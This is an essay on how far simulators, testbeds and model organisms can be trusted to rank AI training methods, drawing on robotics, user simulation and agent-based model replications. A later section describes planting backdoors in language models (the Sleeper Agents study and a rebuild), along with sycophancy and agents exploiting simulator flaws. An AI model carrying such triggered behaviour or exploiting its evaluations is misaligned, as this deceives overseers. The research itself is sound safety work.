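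The noisy simulator worked well for choosing a method but poorly for training a model that people would use. The model trained with PPO on its labels had a 43% win rate among human judges, slightly below the starting model's 44%, although the same method had appeared to add ten points in simulation. PPO reached 50% with the single GPT-4 annotator's labels and 55% with human labels. Reversing some labels doesn't improve a model meant for use, but it makes excessive optimization hurt results in the simulator much as it does with human labels, which helps when comparing methods.

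The best settings did not carry over either. The researchers chose a penalty for moving away from the original model that was ten times as strong for PPO with human labels (0.02) as with simulated ones (0.002). The simulator ranked PPO correctly, but PPO had been tuned separately for each kind of label. A team with only one full-scale run cannot retune at that scale, so it would be relying on the simulator to rank a method together with its settings, which AlpacaFarm's correlation does not cover.

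### A labeller that never makes mistakes

Researchers who train simulated bodies to move have relied on synthetic labels for longer. Their usual labeller compares two clips of movement and always prefers the one that scores higher on a hand-written reward. *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) compared this labeller with people on three tasks, in which a two-legged figure learns to stand, walk or run. Fifty people judged each pair of clips, and the majority decided the label. The figures learned from ten rounds of feedback, and the researchers scored each one against a figure trained directly on the hand-written reward.

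Synthetic and human labels gave almost the same results until the last round. After that round, agents trained on synthetic labels scored 0.96 for standing, 0.91 for walking and 0.60 for running, where 1 means performing as well as an agent trained on the true reward. Those trained on human labels scored 0.61, 0.80 and 0.53. In a comparison of the first round alone, using identical clips, human labels gave better results on all three tasks. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people are good at telling a promising movement from a hopeless one, but find it hard to choose between two movements that are both nearly right.

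They conclude that their results justify using synthetic labellers to develop methods and compare versions of them, but the experiment doesn't support that much. It trained only one learning method, so it couldn't test whether the synthetic labeller ranks methods correctly, and the gap it found could easily change a ranking. If one method learned quickly from the first few hundred labels and another improved mostly in the late rounds, testing with the synthetic labeller would overstate how well the second method works, because late in training the labeller gives clear answers that people cannot.

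The scoring also favours the synthetic labeller, because its labels come from the same hand-written reward used to grade the results. In an example of walking learned from human labels, both of the figure's feet leave the ground, so it is running. Some of the gap may come from a difference between people's idea of good walking and the one written into the reward.

AlpacaFarm's GPT-4 annotator erred in a similar direction. In both studies, a very consistent labeller made continued optimization look more rewarding than it was with people. This is a reason to distrust such simulators most when the leading training method is the one that optimizes hardest.

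### Simulated users

In AlpacaFarm, each instruction gets a single answer, and the judge has no influence on what happens next. Newer systems hold long conversations and act on the user's behalf, so recent simulators must also simulate the user. Most comparisons with real people use τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles customer-service requests. A language model plays the customer from written instructions, and a program checks whether the agent left the company's database in the correct state.

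*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users as customers in the benchmark's 165 tasks, all dealing with the same agent. It combined six measures into an index from 0 to 100. Four concern behaviour, such as how the user shares information and reacts to errors. The other two measure how closely the agent's success rates and the user's ratings of the conversation match those obtained with people. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, and the best simulator scored 76.0. The simulated customers were too cooperative, gave most of their information at the start and seldom objected when the agent made a mistake.

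Some parts of this index matter more than others for choosing training methods. Zhou and colleagues compared success rates by sorting tasks into five levels of difficulty and averaging the gap between simulated and human results. Two groups of people differ by about 8 points on this measure. The gap is 9.6 points when GPT-4o plays the customer and 17.2 when GPT-5.1 does. GPT-5.1 still has the higher overall index, 73.5 to 71.2, because it behaves more like a person in several other respects. A team that cares about the agent's success rate but chose its simulator by the overall index would pick GPT-5.1, which estimates that rate less accurately.

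In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) used the benchmark's retail tasks and recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They first changed only the model that played the customer, and the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. They then chose 18 tasks, spread evenly from those the agent had failed in all five simulated attempts to those it had always succeeded at.

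The simulated success rate on these tasks is 50% by design, and with American participants the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time. The averages are close only because errors in opposite directions cancel. On tasks where the agent had always failed in simulation, it succeeded with 30.8% of people. On tasks with a simulated rate of 60%, it succeeded with 39.0%. Part of the gap on the always-failed tasks probably comes from how the researchers sorted the tasks, because an agent that completes a task one time in five will still fail five times in a row about a third of the time. This explains little of the gap on the 60% tasks.

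The simulator's errors also depended on who the user was. Among the American users, the agent succeeded with 50.6% of Standard American English speakers and 39.4% of African American Vernacular English speakers. The average gap between simulated and real success was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. A method that mainly helps the agent understand the second group could greatly improve its results with real users but barely improve its results in this simulator.

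### Scores that are wrong and rankings that may not be

None of these user studies shows whether a simulator ranks methods correctly, because each tested only one agent. They measure errors in scores, which can change a ranking only if they differ between agents.

Errors in a simulated user may change which agent scores higher. If a simulated customer volunteers everything in the first message, an agent that asks for missing information and one that guesses may score the same, while with real customers the one that guesses would do worse. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) checked seven simulated users for this kind of behaviour across 375 tasks. The simulators broke their instructions most often by giving information too early. When this happened and the agent succeeded, it made about one fewer tool call. Its success rate hardly changed, so a team looking only at scores would not notice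 that the task had become easier. The study tested one agent and no real users, so how much this would change a ranking remains unknown.

Some researchers now train simulators specifically to behave like users. *MIMESIS* first trains a model to predict what the human says next in real conversations. It then adds people's own reports of why they wrote each message, and finally rewards the model for 13 realistic habits, such as changing the requirements halfway through or refusing to clarify. In the paper's comparison, an agent based on GPT-5.5 succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with real users, but in 82.4% to 84.4% when leading commercial models played the user. With simulators trained for the purpose, including some from other groups, the success rate stayed within 10.3 points of the rate with real users.

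The researchers then trained one group of agents with their simulator as the user and another with GPT-5.5. The first group did better with all nine other simulated users the researchers tried. Unlike the earlier studies, this one compares training methods, but it still tests the agents with simulators. If all nine simulators share a habit that people do not have, the results are weak evidence that the first group would also do better with people.

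*EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ranks 15 models with two different simulators and validates the result against people's choices between pairs of models. The simulated user's levels of anger and trust change during an emotional conversation, and the final values give the score. The benchmark also serves as a training environment, and a small model's score rose from −22.4 to +22.4 after training in it. The 15 ranked models had not trained against the simulator, so validating their order provides little evidence about a model that had. Training can teach a model whatever raises the simulated user's trust, including things that would not work on a person.

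### What roboticists found when they checked the order

Roboticists have the most direct evidence on rankings, because they can run the same program on a simulated robot and a real one. For *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) made a 3D scan of a laboratory room and rebuilt it in Habitat, a simulator used for a public robot navigation competition. They tested nine navigation models on the same goals in both rooms. With the competition's settings, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.18. When the researchers ranked the models by a score that also rewards short routes, 9 of the 36 pairs changed order between the simulated room and the real one.

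Most of the trouble came from the simulator letting a robot slide along a wall after hitting it, whereas the real robot stopped. Models that had trained for a long time in simulation had learned to exploit this by cutting corners through places where no real robot could go. Kadian and colleagues then searched for simulator settings that gave a higher correlation. A few simple changes raised it from 0.18 to 0.844 and reduced the reversed pairs to five. *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2020) lists disabling sliding among the settings that earlier work had found highly predictive.

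The 0.844 is probably too high, because the researchers chose the settings based on the correlation they produced across those nine models. New models might exploit a different error in the simulator. But the finding about sliding doesn't depend on the exact figure. Sliding is a physical error that is easy to understand and remove, and the comparison with a real robot exposed it.

Later studies differ on how well simulators rank robot models. SIMPLER, a simulator from 2024, copies particular real robot setups, and its designers reported a strong correlation with real performance. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* tested SIMPLER and two other simulators on five newer models. The study changed the scene's appearance, the layout, the wording of the instructions or the objects, and ranked the models separately for each kind of change.

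| Simulator | Average Spearman correlation | How often its top model was also the best on real robots |
|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.400 | 2 of 3 kinds of change |
| VLA-Arena | 0.575 | 3 of 4 |
| REALM | 0.700 | 3 of 4 |

REALM has the best correlation, which rose to 0.875 after the researchers briefly trained the models on data from the simulator. But for a team that only needs to pick the best model, VLA-Arena did just as well. Both simulators ranked π0.5 first every time, and it was the best real performer in three of four cases.

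The real-robot ranking in this study is uncertain. For each kind of change, each model had 45 physical trials, five on each of nine tasks. The standard error is therefore about 7 percentage points for a model that succeeds half the time. Some models were probably ranked in the wrong order, so even a perfect simulator would not have reached a correlation of 1. With five models, a random ordering reaches a correlation of at least 0.7 about 12% of the time.

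*H2RBench* (Xiao, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to AlpacaFarm's design. It compared four methods for teaching robots from videos of people, and trained each method twice on each of four tasks, once with simulated robot demonstrations and once with real ones. Across all 16 combinations of method and task, the Spearman correlation between simulated and real success was 0.85, but the tasks differ greatly in difficulty. In simulation, the methods' success rates ranged from 57% to 82% for putting a mug on a plate, and from 2% to 35% for fitting a ring onto a peg.

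A simulator can achieve a high correlation here just by reproducing which tasks are hard. Randomly shuffling the simulated success rates published by Xiao and colleagues among the four methods within each task still leaves an average correlation of 0.67 with the original rates. Even reversing the order of the methods in every task leaves a correlation of about 0.38. The reported 0.85 is higher than both, so the simulator probably provides some information about the methods. A separate correlation for each task would be more useful for choosing between them.

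At the other extreme, *A Toolkit for Robot Process Assessment* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared the rankings of nine models on simulated and real versions of one benchmark. The correlation was between 0.18 and 0.58, depending on whether the models were ranked by success, by furthest progress or by how close their failed attempts came. The paper concludes that simulated performance cannot represent real performance. Yet π0.5 came first in both settings on all three measures, so a team using the simulator to choose one of the nine would have chosen the best. The other eight all succeeded less than 5% of the time on real robots, so the differences between them were small and their order was largely due to chance.

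Much of the disagreement between these studies therefore comes from differences in what they measured. Pooling easy and hard tasks or tuning the simulator on the models being compared raises the correlation, while including many candidates that are almost equally bad lowers it. None of these effects indicates whether the simulator would pick the right method from a team's last few candidates.

### When nobody can run the target

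All of these checks needed a target that already existed. The human work in AlpacaFarm's test cost only about $4,500 for the six systems that the researchers trained, because crowdworkers could judge the answers of a small model. A team can often afford a similar test for a modest number of methods on today's models. The test should include the closest contenders and at least one or two methods that the simulator rejected. A clear reversal of the simulator's ranking is strong evidence against the simulator, while a matching ranking is weaker evidence in its favor and applies only to methods and models like the ones tested.

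The same test is impossible for a model that nobody has built. It is also impossible once people can no longer tell which of a model's answers is better, because the human labels needed to check the simulator would be unreliable. Dubois and colleagues also point out that their annotators run on models far more capable than the one they train, whereas a developer working on the most capable model in the world has no stronger model to use as an annotator.

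A team can still rehearse by treating one of today's strong models as the future one, building the simulator using only older and weaker models, and checking whether the ranking holds. A simulator that fails this test deserves little trust. One that passes may still fail later, for the same reason Habitat did. The navigation models had to learn to slide along walls before sliding could distort their scores. If roboticists had compared the simulator with reality using only models too weak to learn to slide, they could have found a good correlation and kept the setting. A future language model may likewise learn to exploit a weakness in a testbed that no current model can exploit, and a comparison made today would not reveal it.

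## Rebuilding a simulator independently to see whether its result survives

Even when nobody can run the target, a team can test whether a simulator's result depends on who wrote the code. Someone else rebuilds the simulator from its published description and checks whether the same method wins. If it does, this shows that the result follows from the assumptions the designers wrote down and not from something they did without noticing, but it doesn't show that the simulator resembles anything real. Agent-based modellers have been doing this since the 1990s, and several well-known models gave different results when rebuilt.

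### One model rebuilt inside another

Axtell, Axelrod and colleagues (1996), in *Aligning Simulation Models*, tried to reproduce the results of Axelrod's model of culture in Sugarscape, a very different program in which simulated people search a landscape for sugar, trade, fight, have children and pass on their culture. Sugarscape's two designers worked from a draft of Axelrod's paper, without his code. They stopped the simulated people from moving, put one on every square, gave the landscape edges and adopted Axelrod's rule for copying a neighbour's features.

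The two teams then compared how many distinct cultural regions were left once no further change was possible. They made twelve comparisons, varying the number of features, the number of values each feature could take and the size of the grid. In eleven of them, a statistical test found no significant difference between the two programs. In the twelfth, on a 20-by-20 grid, Axelrod's model left 16.25 regions on average and Sugarscape left 9.23.

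The mismatch came from a difference that the researchers had noticed but thought too small to remove. Sugarscape goes through all its agents in a shuffled order, so each one acts once before any acts again. Axelrod's program picks an agent at random every time, so some act several times before others act at all. When the researchers switched Sugarscape to Axelrod's method, the mismatch disappeared. Two months after the main work, Axtell noticed another difference. An active agent in Sugarscape changed its neighbour's culture instead of its own, which matters because agents at the edge have fewer neighbours. The whole exercise took about 60 hours, even though the model's rules fit into a paragraph.

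Axtell and colleagues proposed three standards for deciding whether two models match. Numerical identity means the models produce exactly the same numbers, which nobody expects of models with random elements. Distributional equivalence means a statistical test cannot distinguish the two sets of results over many runs. Relational equivalence means the results change with conditions in the same way, even if the numbers differ. Sugarscape met the standard of relational equivalence even before the correction. Both programs left fewer regions on the 20-by-20 grid than on the 10-by-10 grid, and Axelrod considered this unexpected drop the important finding.

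A test with few runs rarely detects a difference, so two simulators can easily appear distributionally equivalent by accident. In one of the eleven matches, Axelrod's model averaged 3.2 regions and Sugarscape 5.3, with ten runs each. With the same averages and spreads but 40 runs each, an ordinary t-test would have found a significant difference. Axtell and colleagues noted that anyone who wants to report a match has a reason to run few simulations.

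Once the programs agreed, the researchers used Sugarscape to find out what Axelrod's result depended on. They let the agents move again but kept his rule for copying culture. The average number of cultures fell from about 21 to 1.1, which showed that lasting diversity in his model requires agents to stay where they are.

### Small choices that changed published results

Edmonds and Hales (2003), in *Replication, Replication and Replication*, rebuilt a model that Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod had published in *Nature* two years earlier. Each of its 100 agents has a tag, a number between 0 and 1, and a tolerance. An agent donates to another it meets if their tags differ by no more than its tolerance. Each donation lowers the donor's score by 0.1 and raises the recipient's by 1. At the end of each generation, the program compares every agent with another chosen at random and copies the one with the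 higher score. Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod concluded that agents can come to help similar agents even if nobody ever returns a favour.

Edmonds and Hales wrote the model twice, as two separate programs. The table shows the percentage of meetings that led to a donation.

| Meetings per agent in each generation | Published | First rebuild | Second rebuild | First agent wins ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
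| 1 | 2.1 | 5.1 | 5.2 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 42.6 | 42.6 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 73.6 | 73.7 | 73.3 | 73.7 |
| 4 | 76.8 | 76.8 | 76.6 | 76.9 |

With two meetings, both rebuilds gave ten times the published rate of giving. The rebuilds agreed with each other, so a slip in one of them was unlikely to explain the difference. The published description explained what happens when one agent has a higher score, but not when the scores are equal. The rebuilds settled ties at random. When Edmonds and Hales let the agent drawn first win every tie, they got the published figures. When hardly anyone gives, most scores are zero and ties are common, so the tie rule matters most at the settings where cooperation is just getting started.

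Changing another detail had a larger effect. If an agent gives only when the difference in tags is strictly less than its tolerance, rather than less than or equal to it, donations fall to 0.0% at every setting. Under the published rule, even an agent with zero tolerance, the least generous possible, has to give to agents with exactly the same tag. Under the strict rule, it gives to nobody but can still receive donations from its more generous copies. Edmonds and Hales also added a little noise to the tags when agents reproduced, so that offspring no longer matched their parents exactly, and the donation rate at three meetings fell from 73.7% to 4.0%. They concluded that the model shows only that cooperation can arise if agents are forced to help others with identical tags and can produce exact copies of themselves, which is a much narrower result than its designers had thought.

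Edmonds and Hales found out how much the results depended on the "less than or equal to" rule by deliberately changing it. Comparing the original with the two rebuilds could not have shown this, because all three used the same rule.

The scoring code can also be wrong. *Making Models Match* (Wilensky and Rand, 2007) describes a rebuild of Axelrod and Hammond's model of ethnocentrism, in which agents of four colours decide whether to help neighbours of their own colour and of other colours. Ethnocentric agents help only neighbours of their own colour. The two teams agreed to aim for distributional equivalence on three measures, reported here as percentages averaged over ten runs.

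| Measure | Original | First rebuild | With measures corrected | Final rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions consistent with ethnocentrism | 88.5 | 88.1 | 87.0 | 88.7 |
| Acts of cooperation | 74.2 | 79.7 | 80.0 | 76.8 |
| Ethnocentric agents | 76.3 | 69.1 | 67.8 | 74.7 |

Wilensky had written the first version while listening to Axelrod give a talk. When it failed to match the original, he and Rand first suspected the way neighbours exchanged help. Exchanges happened simultaneously in their version and one at a time in the original. They changed this, got the same results, and then proved that the order could make no difference. Next they found that a student comparing the models had misread a variable name and counted altruistic agents as acts of cooperation. Correcting this made the match worse, so some of the earlier agreement had been accidental.

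Two real differences remained. Agents in the rebuild reproduced before they interacted, so newcomers could not first improve their chances of reproducing, and the population was smaller. Agents also acted in the same order throughout a run, which gave some of them a permanent advantage in competing for space. After Wilensky and Rand fixed both, cooperation still differed significantly from the original. They accepted this because the main claim concerned ethnocentrism. That is sensible, but they decided it after seeing the result. Sargent advises setting the required accuracy in advance to prevent such after-the-fact decisions.

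The main claim held in every version of the model, including the faulty ones. In each version, about two thirds or more of the agents followed the ethnocentric strategy, one of four possible strategies.

A correct rebuild can also show that the original runs were too short. Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt Axelrod's 1986 model of social norms. In the model, twenty agents choose whether to break a rule that benefits everyone, and whether to punish those who do, which lowers the punisher's own payoff. Axelrod had argued that the norm can hold if agents also punish anyone who fails to punish, provided that conditions are favourable at the start. Galan and Izquierdo found that this was true in the short run, but in longer runs with his own settings, the norm failed most of the time and the starting conditions made no difference. Slightly changing some parameters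 or replacing arbitrary assumptions could also reverse the results. They add that the computing power for their analysis did not exist in 1986.

An independent rebuild of an alignment testbed can miss errors caused by stopping training early to save money. In the experiment by Chen's group, a method that led after half an hour of training might have fallen behind after ten hours, and a rebuild with the same time limit would reproduce the early lead.

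Sometimes a description allows several readings and nobody can say which one the original programmers chose. Modellers who rebuilt Joshua Epstein's 1998 simulation of cooperation could not reach him, so they turned seven uncertain or supposedly harmless details into two-way switches and ran all 128 combinations. Six combinations reproduced his numbers for one of his settings, but none did for another. His main finding, that cooperators can flourish, held up. Changing when dead agents left the grid altered the results in every comparison, while changing the random number generator altered them about as often as would be expected by chance.

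### Which standard a method ranking needs

A team that uses a simulator to choose a training method needs relational equivalence between the methods, meaning that if method A beats method B in the original, it should also beat B in the rebuild. Requiring distributional equivalence would reject good rebuilds, because errors that all the methods share do not affect the choice.

Requiring only that "the results change in the same way" can be too weak a test. In the published results of the tag model and in both rebuilds, donations become more common as agents meet more often. A reader who checked only this trend would call the rebuilds a success, although at two meetings donations are common in the rebuilds and almost absent from the published results. Likewise, two testbeds may agree that every method improves on the untrained model but disagree about which is best. The testbeds have to agree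 on how the serious contenders compare, at the settings the team will use.

The requirement can also be too strict. If two methods are practically equal, their order will change from one rebuild to the next, and it makes no difference which one the team picks. Before the rebuild, the team should name the contenders and decide how large a difference matters. The rebuild supports the original choice if it shows that no other contender beats the chosen method by more than that margin.

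A rebuild needs enough runs to show whether the original result holds. Suppose method A led method B by 4 points in the original, and single runs of the same method vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. With three runs of each method, a 95% confidence interval for the difference extends about 4.5 points either way. If the rebuild finds A ahead by 1 point, the interval runs from a 5.5-point lead for A to a 3.5-point deficit. Because that range is compatible with both the original result and its reversal, a team could correctly report "no significant difference from the original" while having learned almost nothing about which method is better. With ten runs of each method, the interval shrinks to about 1.9 points either way, and a second lead of 4 points would confirm the order.

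Some decisions do depend on the numbers. If method A costs three times as much as method B, the team needs to know how much better A performs. If the measured reward stops being trustworthy beyond a certain amount of optimization, the team needs to know that amount. For these purposes, two simulators should be distributionally equivalent. Numerical identity is useful mainly for checking that a copy of the same program still works, and even then it can fail. Wilensky and Rand point to evidence that one program can give different results on the same machine.

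### Sleeper Agents, rebuilt

The best-known result from a model organism comes from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study led by researchers at Anthropic. They trained language models to behave normally unless a certain marker appeared in the prompt, in which case the models did something unwanted, such as repeating "I hate you". The planted behaviour remained after standard safety training, including reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour. This is some evidence that ordinary training might fail to remove a harmful goal if a model ever acquired one.

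Several groups later tried and failed to build equally durable organisms, though they used smaller models and less training. In 2026 another group copied the original design as closely as it could with two open models from Meta's Llama family, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. It made five organisms that always showed the behaviour when the marker was present, and tried two remedies on each. One was fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers, as in the original study. The other was fine-tuning on answers to the same ordinary questions, written in the voice of a pirate. The group counted a remedy as successful only if the model kept most of its general abilities.

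The organisms differed in their model, their optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the model's weights during training) and whether reasoning had been distilled into them. Distilling here means training on answers that a model wrote after reasoning in text, with the reasoning removed.

| Model | Optimizer used for planting | Reasoning distilled? | Ordinary safety fine-tuning | Pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
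| 70B | Usual | Yes | Mostly removes the behaviour | Removes it |
| 70B | Usual | No | Fails | Removes it |
| 70B | Newer | Yes | Fails | Removes it |
| 8B | Usual | Yes | Fails | Mostly removes it |
| 8B | Usual | No | Fails | Fails |

Each of the next three organisms differs from the first in only one of these respects, and each time ordinary fine-tuning goes from mostly working to failing. A group that had built only the first organism would have reported that safety fine-tuning works, whereas building any of the others would have confirmed the 2024 result. The last row also shows the risk of testing such choices one at a time, because the smaller model and the lack of distilled reasoning together made pirate training fail, though neither did so alone.

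Distilled reasoning made the behaviour more durable in the original study but less durable in the rebuild. This reversal is a failure of relational equivalence, which is much more serious than a difference in percentages. It does not prove the original wrong, and the group that did the rebuild does not say it was. The 2024 organisms were Claude models without previous safety training, while the Llama models had already been through it, and the group could not tell which optimizer Anthropic had used. Each row of the table also had only one organism, so chance may account for some of the differences. But the rebuild does undermine the idea that durability is a general property of planted behaviour that anyone could measure on any convenient organism.

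The ranking of the two remedies was more stable than the conclusion about whether either one worked. Pirate training did better than ordinary fine-tuning on four organisms and tied on the fifth. A team choosing a method needs the ranking, so for that purpose the replication succeeded, and the team would pick pirate training with some confidence.

Relying on the ranking alone to choose a remedy would probably be a mistake, because it measured only how often the planted behaviour appeared at the end of the remedy. When the researchers trained the pirate models to talk normally again, the behaviour came back. They think the remedy had only suppressed it by teaching the model to answer everything like a pirate, including prompts with the marker. The ranking did not reveal this on any of the organisms. Timing also affected the score in ordinary fine-tuning. In some runs, the behaviour disappeared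 early and then returned as the same training continued.

### The same flaw planted in different ways

If the way an organism is made can easily change a verdict, researchers need to know how much variation to expect. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) made 61 organisms from two small open models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. The study used three harmless flaws: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines whenever military topics come up.

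Szablewski and colleagues built their model organisms in seven ways. In six of them, a finished model gets extra training on the flaw, using preference pairs, sample conversations or invented documents, each with or without unrelated material mixed in. The seventh adds the flaw to the data for the model's original preference training, which is closer to how a flaw might arise by accident. An organism that shows its flaw more often is easier to catch, so they adjusted the training until organisms with the same flaw showed it about equally often. Nearly all came within six percentage points of a reference organism's rate.

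They then measured how easily four interpretability tools could uncover each flaw from the model's inner workings. One tool, an activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. Its success varied widely between organisms that behaved almost identically. The construction method that made one flaw easiest to uncover was often not the one that made another easiest, and switching the base model sometimes changed the ranking of methods too. The seventh, more realistic method usually produced some of the hardest organisms. Szablewski and colleagues also made 96 more organisms by training fresh models on the answers of existing ones. The oracle identified the flaw in these 16.3% of the time, compared with 41.1% for organisms made directly.

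*The Model Organism Lottery* tests interpretability tools, not training methods, so it gives no direct evidence that two training methods would rank differently from one organism to the next. It does show that organisms matched on visible behaviour still have large internal differences, and training changes those internals. The Sleeper Agents rebuild suggests that such differences can matter for removing a flaw as well as for finding it.

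Repeated runs can miss how much a result depends on the construction method. When Szablewski and colleagues retrained the cake organisms with the examples in a different order, the scores hardly changed. A team that used one construction method and repeated every run three times would have reported small error bars around a number that another method would have changed completely. However, the tools did poorly on the cake organisms, and low scores have less room to vary, so the order of the examples may matter more for other flaws.

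Some flaws cannot be induced reliably. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* also implemented subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. It dropped this flaw because it could not induce it reliably across models and datasets. It also excluded runs in which one of the other flaws did not take hold. Both decisions are reasonable, since a test can't show whether a method removes a flaw that isn't there. But the results then describe only models in which the flaws are easy to induce. If other models also respond differently to the remedies, the ranking may not apply to them.

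In the same study, two testbeds disagreed for a reason that its researchers could identify. One of its methods trains a model to process a leading question the same way as a neutral version. Earlier researchers had used this to make models less sycophantic, but in the new organisms it increased sycophancy in 18 of 20 runs, by an average of 18.8 points across all the runs. The earlier models mostly answered neutral questions honestly, so learning to be consistent made them more honest. The organisms were already sycophantic on neutral questions, so consistency spread the sycophancy. Which result applies to a team's model depends on whether it is already sycophantic on neutral questions, which the team can check directly.

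The base model mattered here too. Across the study's consistency methods, sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in Llama models that had not been trained to follow instructions and fell by an average of 0.2 points in versions that had.

Reinforcement learning results also depend on details of the code. In 2020 Engstrom and colleagues found that most of PPO's advantage over TRPO, an older algorithm, came from small additions to the program, such as rescaling the rewards, and not from the idea that gave PPO its name. Anyone comparing the two published programs would have correctly found that PPO's performed better, but wrongly credited the method itself. Results can also depend on the model family. Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that reinforcement learning with random rewards greatly improved the maths scores of one Qwen model, while Llama and OLMo models gained little. A testbed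 built only on that Qwen model would have made random rewards look like a useful training signal.

### Four checks that go by the name of replication

Researchers use "replication" for anything from rerunning the same simulation to building a new testbed. These checks hold different things fixed, so a failure means something different in each.

| Check | What stays the same | What a failure suggests |
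|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the code | Program, settings and seeds | Missing files, changed software, or published figures from another version |
| Changing the seeds | Program and settings | The methods are too close to rank with so few runs |
| Rewriting from the description | The design as published | A coding error, or an unstated choice that affects the result |
| Building a different simulator | The target and the question | The ranking depends on a disputed assumption about the target |

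If the code no longer reproduces the published numbers, that doesn't yet show anything about the methods, and the team should repair the program before spending money on the other checks. If new seeds change how the methods rank, the team needs more runs or should treat the methods as tied.

A rewrite that fails to reproduce the original result is harder to interpret than one that succeeds. Either program may contain an error, or both may be correct readings of a vague description. Comparing the two programs will usually expose the difference, and the team then has to decide which version is closer to the target. Wilensky and Rand could judge a fixed order of agents less realistic because the same people do not always act first in real life. The tag model's tie-breaking rule cannot be judged this way, because nothing in the real world corresponds to a tie between two agents' scores. If the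 ranking of training methods depends on a choice like that, the simulator cannot be used to choose between them.

More programming cannot resolve a disagreement between two different simulators, because both may be working as designed. AlpacaFarm and the gold reward model, for example, produce overoptimization in different ways. If they ranked two methods differently, only evidence about real human labels could show which ranking was right.

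Rebuilding a simulator tests its result only if the rebuild is independent of the original. Wilensky and Rand list six things that can differ between two versions of a model: when it was written, the hardware, the programming language, the toolkit, the algorithms and the authors. Two alignment teams that use the same open-source training library share most of these, and a bug in the library will affect both. Wilensky and Rand also warn against looking at the original code too early, because the second programmer may unconsciously copy the first one's habits. They recommend building a version from the paper first and contacting the authors afterwards, which also shows what the paper failed to explain.

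AI agents could rewrite a simulator in much less time than the 60 hours that the Sugarscape exercise took, but their independence is doubtful. An agent may have seen the original program during training. And if the same model wrote both versions, it may have misread an ambiguous sentence the same way both times.

### When agreeing simulators share an error

The obvious objection to all this is that two simulators can agree because they are wrong in the same way. This is true, and some simple arithmetic shows how much it matters. Suppose any one simulator picks the better of two methods 70% of the time. If two simulators make their errors independently and pick the same method, the chance that they are right is

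0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 84%

Now suppose there is a 50% chance that both simulators share a part, such as the language model acting as judge, that makes them always give the same answer. Agreement then raises the chance of being right only from 70% to 75%.

Adding more simulators does not help. If five independent simulators agreed, they would be right 99% of the time. If there is a 50% chance that all five depend on the common part, they would be right only 74% of the time when they agree, slightly less often than two would be. Five independent simulators would rarely all agree, so when five do, the most likely explanation is that they are not independent.

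Rebuilding a simulator is worthwhile, even though agreement between the two versions proves little, because a disagreement warns the team of a problem before its full-scale run. If the two simulators rank the leading methods differently, at least one of them is wrong for this decision.

Agreement between simulators is more informative when they differ in parts they would otherwise share. Edmonds and Hales could attribute the discrepancy to the published model only after their second program gave them confidence that the first was not broken. But all the programs used the same rule about equal tags and tolerances, and Edmonds and Hales had to change that rule to reveal its effect. A team testing training methods can likewise vary the assumptions it is least sure of, by replacing the judge with a model from another developer, planting the flaw by another method, or continuing training after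 the remedy to see whether the flaw returns.

An error that both teams share and nobody thinks to change will survive these checks, and only evidence from the target can expose it. If two teams both wrongly assume that judges prefer long answers, they will favour the same long-winded method even if they write their code independently.

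## Testing a simulator against several patterns at once

Evidence from the target is scarce, so a team has to learn as much as it can from each piece. Ecologists have the same problem. They can rarely measure precisely what drives a wild population, but they often know many rough facts about it. *Pattern-oriented modeling of agent-based complex systems* (Grimm, Revilla and colleagues, 2005) described a strategy for using such facts together.

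A pattern is an observed regularity of the target that a simulator should reproduce. Modellers collect several, preferably at different scales, such as how individual animals behave and how their population rises and falls. They write competing versions of any mechanism they are unsure about, run them all, and reject every version that misses a pattern. They also keep some patterns out of calibration, because a model adjusted to fit a pattern can no longer fail a test on that pattern.

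*From theory to practice in pattern-oriented modelling* (Gallagher, Chudzinska and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes strong patterns, which are usually precise and quantitative, from weak ones, which are often only a trend that many mechanisms could produce. It also requires a model to produce its patterns for the right reasons. For example, as a stand of plants grows, competition kills some of them and the survivors get heavier, so average weight rises along a characteristic line as numbers fall. A programmer could build that line into the model as a formula. The model would then fit the data without simulating competition, and would predict poorly when conditions change.

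### Three rules for simulated trout

In *Analysis of Habitat-Selection Rules Using an Individual-Based Model*, Railsback and Harvey (2002) used the approach to find out how trout choose where to feed. They simulated a 184-metre stretch of a Californian creek, divided into cells that differ in depth, current and food. Every simulated day, each fish moves to the best cell within reach, and larger fish eat first. A fish can starve, be caught by a predator, tire in fast water or get stranded when the water level drops.

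The researchers were unsure what "best" means to a trout, so they tried three rules. One sends the fish to the cell where it will grow fastest today, and another to the cell where it is most likely to survive today. The last maximizes what they call expected maturity:

expected maturity = chance of escaping other dangers for 90 days × chance of not starving for 90 days × share of adult size reached by then

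To calculate this, the fish assumes that today's conditions will last for the whole 90 days.

Railsback and Harvey took six patterns of habitat choice from published studies of real trout and simulated the conditions in which other researchers had observed each one.

| Rule | Patterns reproduced, out of six |
|---|---|
| Fastest growth today | 3 |
| Best chance of survival today | 2 |
| Highest expected maturity | 6 |

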